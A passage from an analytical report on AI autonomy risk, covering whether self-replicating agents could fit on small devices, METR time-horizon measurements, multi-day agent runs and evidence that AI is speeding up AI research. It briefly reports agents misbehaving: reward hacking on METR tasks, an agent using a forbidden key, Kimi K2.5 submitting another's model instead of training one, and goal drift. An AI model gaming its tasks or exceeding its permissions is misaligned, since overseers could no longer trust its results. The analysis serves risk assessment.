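A small model that matched GLM-5.2 on the eight emulated devices would have passed only a simplified test, in which every device had an open connection. It might also have installed a different model instead of a copy of itself, as GLM-5.2 did. For an agent to copy itself, weights included, the model it runs on must be able to run on the devices it reaches.

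Memory makes this difficult. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 13.5 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight, more than three times the memory of one television box. Llama3.1-8B, compressed the same way, would need about 4 gigabytes, all of a box's memory, leaving none for the box's own software. An agent could divide its model among several boxes, but in the demonstration people divided the model, and it ran very slowly.

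Saxton ran into the same limit on a small computer that controls lights at home and has 4 gigabytes of memory. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights ran well, at about 13 tokens per second, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of devices. The version with 4 billion weights needed about 3.6 gigabytes, and the computer had only 3 free. Six prompts to one model are very weak evidence about small models in general, but the memory figures illustrate the trade-off. The models that fit easily on such devices are far smaller than the 9-billion-weight model that succeeded on most of Zhou and Freeman's hardware.

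Better small models and devices with more memory would narrow this gap. A convincing test would use real devices with their normal passwords. A model of 30 billion weights or fewer would have to install itself, split itself across several devices if necessary, and then make the next copy using only those devices.

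## How long agents work without people

A replicating agent has to keep working when nobody is there to correct it. Guan and colleagues' agent did so for a week, but with a scaffold that people had written just for that purpose. For agents in general, the most widely cited figure is METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take a human, not how many hours the agent can run alone. The evidence about running time comes mainly from AI companies' accounts of their own long runs.

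### How METR measures time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.
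2. An agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and correct the scores.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five.

The curve has this form, where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

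*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 0.56. The agent then completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 65% of four-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 32% of 48-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is one hour. The first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar gap: 14.5 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%. The lower figure matters more for unattended work, because nobody is there to discard failed attempts.

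A 50% success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it solved about a third on every attempt, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, not to how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent that is five times faster would finish a 16-hour task in about three hours. An agent can also run for 16 hours and achieve nothing. PostTrainBench's ten-hour limit applies to running time, so it cannot be compared with a ten-hour horizon.

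The human times come from people who are new to the task, like a freelancer or someone in their first week at a company. An employee who already knows the code would often be faster. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an agent can replace two days of an experienced employee's work.

### The estimates for 2026

The best 50% horizon rose from about five hours to about a working week within a year.

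| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026, with new tasks | About a working week |

This was faster than some specialists expected. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January, shortly before it emerged that Opus 4.6 had more than doubled the record, her central guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. She gave only a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours.

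The May estimate had a wide margin of error, and METR added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR released a new task suite on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The working-week figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

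The figures are reasonably consistent. A horizon of 12 hours in February that doubled every 3.6 months would have reached about 46 hours in September, when OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra. This is only a rough check, because the November figure comes from different tasks.

### Why the older tasks no longer measure the best models

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or longer. Strong agents solve nearly all the short tasks, so their horizon estimates depend heavily on the few long ones. If one agent solved 20 of the 31 long tasks and another solved 23, the curve from the earlier example would give the second agent more than double the horizon of the first, although luck could easily explain the difference.

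The estimate for Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain, and Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She also notes that METR more often had to guess how long people would take on long tasks, since hiring experts to spend days on each one is expensive. The new suite includes much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human completion times are also estimates.

With so few informative tasks, small choices in the analysis also matter. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a mistake in how METR had fitted the curves. Fixing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older models less. The fix probably explains why the figure for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12.

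The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with allowances for errors in the human times. A plausible error could multiply or divide a horizon by 2.3, so a 12-hour estimate could mean anything from about 5 to 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, so the growth rate stays the same. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

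Equal steps on METR's chart also do not mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI as the time they take people rises from 2 to 30 minutes, and then get harder much faster. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This affects comparisons with older models more than comparisons among 2026 models, whose 50% horizons are all well above 30 minutes.

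By autumn METR was relying on other evidence for some of its judgements. METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

### Ten thousand agents on one mathematical problem

Some companies have published accounts of runs that lasted for days. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had asked for decades whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speed in a finite time. After about 88 hours, the agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

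People set the goal. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each, and then set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. The agents could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet, and message others in their group.

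The researchers also intervened during the run. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents from other problems to it and gave them the new solution. Later they replaced the agents' model with a version trained further. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to condense each group's best ideas, and shared these with other groups. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

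The 88 hours are therefore the time from launch to proof, during which people made several decisions. OpenAI does not report how long the agents worked between those decisions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but also says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions are fair, because the agents did the mathematics in a direction that people chose.

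After the agents finished, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it, so nobody has to trust the agents' reasoning. People still need to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, but that is far easier than checking the whole proof.

People also had to deal with a dispute over credit. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a closely related problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before it was public. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Either way, the agents built on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed.

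The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million.

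### A search through DNA databases

In the same month, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found an unknown enzyme system. The system has repeated stretches of DNA that resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's biology group had set the goal of finding uncharacterised protein families. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the agents had "only high-level direction" from its scientists. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent spotted the repeats by eye.

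No program could fully check this result the way Lean checks a proof. A program can confirm that the repeats are in the database, but only laboratory experiments can establish what the enzymes do, which was still unknown as of early October.

How much people guided the agents is in dispute. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times, Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. An outsider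 would need the agents' instructions and logs to determine how much people guided them.

The search was also a shorter task than its total of almost 20,000 agent-hours (950 agents running for 21 hours) suggests, because agents can do much of a database search in separate pieces. METR does not count such work as one long task. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence of sustained work, because the agents built on one another's results.

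Anthropic has also given Claude long sessions on a single project. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview each had up to 48 hours to design proteins that would attach to several targets at once. They could use up to 12,500 hours of processor time, equivalent to about 260 processors running throughout. People chose the targets and set both limits.

### Work that a program cannot score

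Progress is harder to judge on tasks whose results no program can check, such as choosing which research question to study next. Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks of this kind to METR's tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

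But the designs are improving. METR rated those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those of models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". There are few of these tasks, so they give little idea of how fast such skills are growing.

Results on real office work are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index.

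Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. Using internal company data, he estimates the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for Google's employees and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. The horizons he extrapolated from METR's results for the same models were 41 and 33 times as long.

The gap is probably real, but these ratios may exaggerate it. Naam discusses the objection that employees sometimes give agents impossible tasks, for instance because a file is missing, which can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. The agent from the earlier example had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, the agent can succeed at most 85% of the time, and its 80% horizon drops to about five minutes even though it is no worse at the solvable tasks. But noticing that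 a task is impossible and asking for the missing file is part of working independently, so a test with only solvable tasks leaves out an important skill.

These tests also score separate tasks, so they are weak evidence of how agents would handle a job such as running a business for several weeks, where today's order determines tomorrow's stock and a bad contract may cause trouble for months.

### How long runs go wrong

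Errors can accumulate over long runs, but agents also fail some fairly short tasks because those tasks require something they cannot do. If failures came only from a constant small chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work, an agent's 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon, because 0.5^0.32 = 0.8. For Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours, that predicts an 80% horizon of 4.7 hours, but the estimate was just over one hour. GPT-5 never solved a third of the tasks near its horizon, which also fits with some tasks requiring abilities that agents lack.

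Agents can also lose track of earlier information when the scaffold shortens or drops older text to make room. This may be why an agent in PostTrainBench used a forbidden key. Written notes help, but someone or something must decide what to keep. In the Navier–Stokes run, no agent could have read all 130 billion tokens, and OpenAI's researchers used Codex to select the ideas worth passing on.

Other runs fail because the agent repeats an approach that isn't working, as often happened in PostTrainBench. Adding more agents may not help if they all run on the same model and settle on the same idea, as Athanor's did. OpenAI's researchers may have avoided this problem by telling different groups to take different approaches.

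An agent's goal can also drift away from what people asked for. In PostTrainBench, Kimi K2.5 was supposed to train a model but took the easier route of submitting one that somebody else had trained. Lean limits this kind of drift in mathematics because it rejects a proof of an easier statement in place of the one people specified. An open-ended task has no such safeguard, and an agent that drifts in the first hour may spend days on the wrong problem. Longer runs also allow more time for unintended actions outside the task.

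### What these runs imply about independence

Like subagents, the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes ran on their operator's own computers, with monitoring and isolation. OpenAI could have stopped them all, so they were not an escaped population. Starting more of them is routine. One copy of the weights on a server can process text for many agents at once, so 10,000 agents do not require 10,000 copies. The number of agents depended on OpenAI's budget.

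How long an agent runs is partly a design choice. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, says his job is now to "write loops", according to Buntz (2026). A loop keeps an agent working until it meets a set condition. Even a weak agent can run for a month in a loop, so running time alone is not evidence of skill.

The agents' achievements in that time are much stronger evidence. The Navier–Stokes run shows that large groups of agents can do difficult research for days with only occasional direction, at least when a program can check the answer. They can also divide up work and build on each other's results, which would help a group of replicating agents. But OpenAI supplied the goal and paid for the computing, and nobody was trying to shut the agents down, so the run is no evidence that they could support themselves or survive opposition.

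A company could measure independence more directly by recording every human intervention in a long run and publishing the longest stretch without one. It could then repeat the run with the same model, budget and starting instructions, but no interventions. If agents solved a problem as hard as Navier–Stokes under those conditions, the whole running time would count as unattended work.

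## What records from AI companies show about AI speeding up AI research

Agents worked on a single assigned problem in the Navier–Stokes run, but a company's records of its everyday work can show whether they also help it build better models sooner. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data for eleven weeks in 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version.

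### How METR measured the pace

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also reviewed employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

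The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. It works roughly as follows.

1. Each model's results on many benchmarks go into a single score.
2. Each score needs a date. For an unreleased model, the relevant date is the day most employees could start using it.
3. METR compares how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date. At that rate, they would rise almost as much in one year as they previously did in two.

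Adding the unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change in pace look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
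| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters more as models' scores approach 100%. A rise from 95% to 98% on a benchmark is a large gain if the last few tasks are much harder than the rest, and a small one if they are only slightly harder. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.3 or 2.5.

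METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress at the time, in which case 1.9 is too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own record would be the better guide. A company that is catching up with its rivals also speeds up relative to its own past, even if the field as a whole does not, and Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025.

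METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish, and some members of the team disagreed with that judgement. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, whose results can be graded by a program or against a clear standard.

### Why METR thinks AI caused most of it

Growth in training compute already contributed to the pace before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if that growth had sped up. METR had Anthropic's figures for the compute used in each kind of training, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

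The remaining explanations are better algorithms, data and training methods. AI may have helped find these improvements, but new employees or more computing power for experiments may have helped too. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

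METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of it by October 2026. The main estimate is that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI accounted for 80% of that increase, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR calls the 80% a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff also disagreed about AI's share.

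Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half. Training compute produces the models, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If AI lets researchers test twice as many ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more chips for testing them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

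software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI doubles a company's effective labour and the company also doubles its research compute. Progress then doubles, but the extra labour alone would have multiplied it by only 1.46 (2^0.55). By this calculation, AI labour accounts for less than half of the increase.

This correction is plausible, but it relies on what Anthropic had reason to do rather than a record of what it did. The two accounts also answer slightly different questions. If the company bought chips because AI had made them more useful, AI caused some of that spending too. But the agents did not produce the chips and would have achieved less without them.

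Money for chips comes partly from selling AI. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early data for 2026 implied eightfold growth over a full year. Better models bring in more revenue for chips, which help build better models. This feedback can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research.

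### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect details that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes intermediate measures of training, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see the range of benchmark estimates, but not METR's reasons for settling on two or for giving AI 80% of the credit.

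Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but outside readers cannot check this finding either because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Theorists disagree about whether bottlenecks will limit acceleration, so the redacted analysis might be the most useful part of the assessment.

Access to the evidence would not settle how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

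Public summaries can leave out important detail, as an example from August shows. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2x and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one indicator in that version. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3x.

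METR also had reasons to be careful with Anthropic, because it needs companies to keep granting it access and acknowledged that criticising redactions could put that access at risk. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

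### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of record on 22 November. In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist argued that developers should track how well their base models predict text. The standard measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. If a model gives probability *p* to each token that actually comes next, then

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

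A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column below converts them to the probability a model typically gives to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
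| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These small differences compound over a passage. Over 100 tokens, the model with a loss of 0.76 would give the correct text a probability about 3 million times (e^15) as high as GPT-4 would.

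In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Developers normally expect the decline to slow instead, because under the usual scaling laws each tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

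The sevenfold figure depends heavily on how slow the preceding period was. GPT-4 came out within about a year of GPT-3.5, and its loss was 0.08 lower. At 0.022 a year, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. Progress must therefore have been quick at first and then very slow for much of 2023 to 2025. The 2026 rate is still fast, but it is only about twice the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

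The record also includes results but not their causes. A low loss could come from a much larger training run, cleaner data, more code in the training data, or a new design that people invented. AI may have contributed to any of these, but the loss alone is not enough to tell whether it did. OpenAI could narrow down the cause by publishing the training compute and the amount of data used for each model. If the newest models had used only slightly more of both, better methods would be the likely cause, though it would still be unclear who or what found them.

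AI progress has also sped up before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This one change in how companies trained and ran models was probably enough to cause the acceleration in the other three.

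That explanation does not work for OpenAI's loss, since writing out reasoning does not lower it. The record therefore adds to METR's assessment, because two companies sped up within a few months of each other on measures with different weaknesses, which makes a fluke in either one less likely. But OpenAI expects AI's largest effect on pretraining to come later. Its post suggests that an "avalanche" of advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which would be an odd forecast if OpenAI thought AI had already produced most of the 2026 fall in loss.

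### What employees say about their own speed

Companies can also simply ask their researchers how much AI helps. The answers vary widely, partly because the questions do.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | Their own output | 4 times |
| AI users surveyed by METR, 2026 | The value of their work | 1.4–2 times |
| The same users | Their speed | 3 times |
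| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Speed at their own work, with the best internal model | About 12 times |

The last figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

In its own survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value because it expected speed to exaggerate the benefit. A researcher who makes a chart in 10 minutes instead of an hour is six times as fast at that task, but if the chart was never worth an hour, the gain in value is much less than sixfold. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. They gave all three estimates at the same time, so the rise is weaker evidence than answers collected a year apart would be.

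METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on this kind of evidence. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. That case rested largely on the survey of 16 employees, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Even a unanimous result from so few people is weak evidence, because if all 16 people in a random sample said no, as many as 17% of the whole staff could still disagree. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because its own tests and the absence of any public report of such automation supported that conclusion.

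Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to state what its leaders believed about the speed-up and suggested having a third party run the employee surveys. An outside survey would remove one source of bias, but employees could still misjudge their own speed.

### METR's trials with software developers

People can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

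The tools have improved enormously since then, and some of the developers had little practice with them, so the slowdown is almost no evidence of how AI affects the speed of work at Anthropic in late 2026. The developers' misjudgment is more relevant, because they had just finished the work and were still wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, and its later estimates pointed to a speed-up. But the design had become less reliable, because developers had come to expect so much from AI that some would not take part and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it. If AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest, a trial that leaves out those five will show no benefit. METR (2026) therefore regards its later result as probably a lower bound on the speed-up. Lower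 pay may also have discouraged people from taking part, since the second study offered $50 an hour and the first $150.

As a result, the most reliable method became hard to use just as the question became important. Companies could still run such trials on their own staff, for example by randomly choosing which teams get a new internal model a month early. The teams that had to wait would get less done, but the company could learn how much the model helped.

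### Why eight times as much code is not eight times as much research

Counts of code don't rely on self-assessment. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024, up from 2.5 times at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. METR researcher Kwa (2026) worked out what this increase might mean for research.

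Researchers also read, think, plan experiments and interpret results. Kwa starts by assuming that coding took half their time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, research output is then

*Y* = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or 2.83. This multiplier changes little under other assumptions about how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, the multiplier is 2.75, which implies that AI has made coding about 23 times faster and that researchers now spend only 17% of their time on it. If code is a good substitute, the multiplier is 2.91, coding is about 5 times faster, and researchers spend 83% of their time on it.

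The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code is still worth as much. AI may speed up low-stakes code far more than code on which an important experiment depends. When Kwa allows for this, the estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with AI as without it. Taking the middle of that range cuts the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and the gain in research to roughly twofold.

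Agents also write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching agents at work and a complete second statistical analysis just to check one result. Such code has some value, but much less per line. Agent-written code can also pass automatic tests without being good enough to accept. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

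Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. He notes that some colleagues disagree, and the estimate seems to depend heavily on a single number. The model assumes that people divide their time in the way that most helps research, but a company that celebrates its code output may encourage them to write too much code.

AI also speeds up a company's research by less than it raises researchers' productivity, because faster researchers still have to wait for chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 2.83-fold gain in labour speeds up research by a factor of 1.77, and doubling the pace would require a 3.5-fold gain. In July, Kwa thought Anthropic might reach this within about a year. METR's central estimate had Anthropic reaching it by October.

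### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the other direction. She starts with METR's doubling and infers, in three steps, the help researchers must be getting. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. **From capability to software.** Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software must do more than double its pace for the total to double. Suppose each used to supply half the growth. Software then has to go from half a unit a year to one and a half, which is three times as fast. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
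2. **From software to labour.** Finding better software takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour must increase by the square of the gain, or between 4 and 9 times.
3. **From then to now.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for the present is 10 times.

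A tenfold gain here means each researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading, which would help much more than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra points out that her figure is surprisingly close to the twelvefold estimate from Anthropic's staff.

Cotra then considers what happens if the effect compounds, with better models speeding up researchers, who build still better models sooner. The outcome depends heavily on how much the pace rises at each step. For illustration, suppose that progress now runs at twice its old pace, and that the pace doubles again each time AI advances as far as it used to in two years. The next three advances of that size would take 12, 6 and 3 months. If the pace rose by only 20% each time, they would take 12, 10 and a little over 8 months. Cotra's own extrapolation is faster than either and leads to superintelligence, AI far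 beyond human ability, within a year. She calls it naive, meaning that it simply continues the pattern.

The measurements do not yet show compounding. METR compares one rate before October 2025 with one rate after it, and a pace that doubled once and then stayed constant would fit that comparison. If progress were compounding, the rate would keep rising within the later period, but the scores are too uncertain to reveal such a rise over a single year. Upward revisions to the estimates would not show compounding either, because the estimates can rise as new models improve the data, even if the true pace has stopped changing.

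The tenfold figure also depends heavily on its inputs. If the true speed-up is 1.4, the first step gives 1.8 instead of 3, and the second gives about 3 instead of 9. Extra computing power for experiments has a similar effect. If software has to improve 2.5 times as fast, the required gain in labour is 6.25 times with research compute on its old trend, but only about 3.1 times if compute has doubled relative to that trend. The match with the Slack polls is weak support because people judge their own speed so badly.

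Cotra's third step gives another reason for doubt. If ideas get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them, progress stays at its new pace or slows down. Estimates of *r*, the return on research effort, do not settle whether this will happen. Cunningham and colleagues, allowing for a speed-up of at most fourfold, found that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. A tenfold speed-up would strengthen the case for runaway acceleration, but how much depends on how far models had to improve to produce it.

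Still, the recent record is a reason to hesitate before dismissing the extrapolation. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR's central estimate is right, this well-informed specialist's forecast was far too low.

### An accelerated team and a loop without people

In 2026, people still led Anthropic's research, using very capable AI tools. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described "signs of life". A researcher who could test far more ideas still had to judge which results were worth keeping. People also hired staff, bought chips and decided when to start a large training run.

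A loop without people would keep producing better AI models after people stopped doing all this work. Speed alone cannot show how close a company is to that point. Under Kwa's formula, output is zero if nobody does the other work, however much code AI writes, while in a model where AI can replace people completely, output continues. Both can fit the same records because people were present throughout. In Kwa's result, for example, eight times as much code implies nearly the same gain whether code is a good or a poor substitute for everything else.

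Mowshowitz relays an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that AI will take over the remaining human tasks at the same rate as the earlier ones. Those remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate, because people have handed over the easiest work first.

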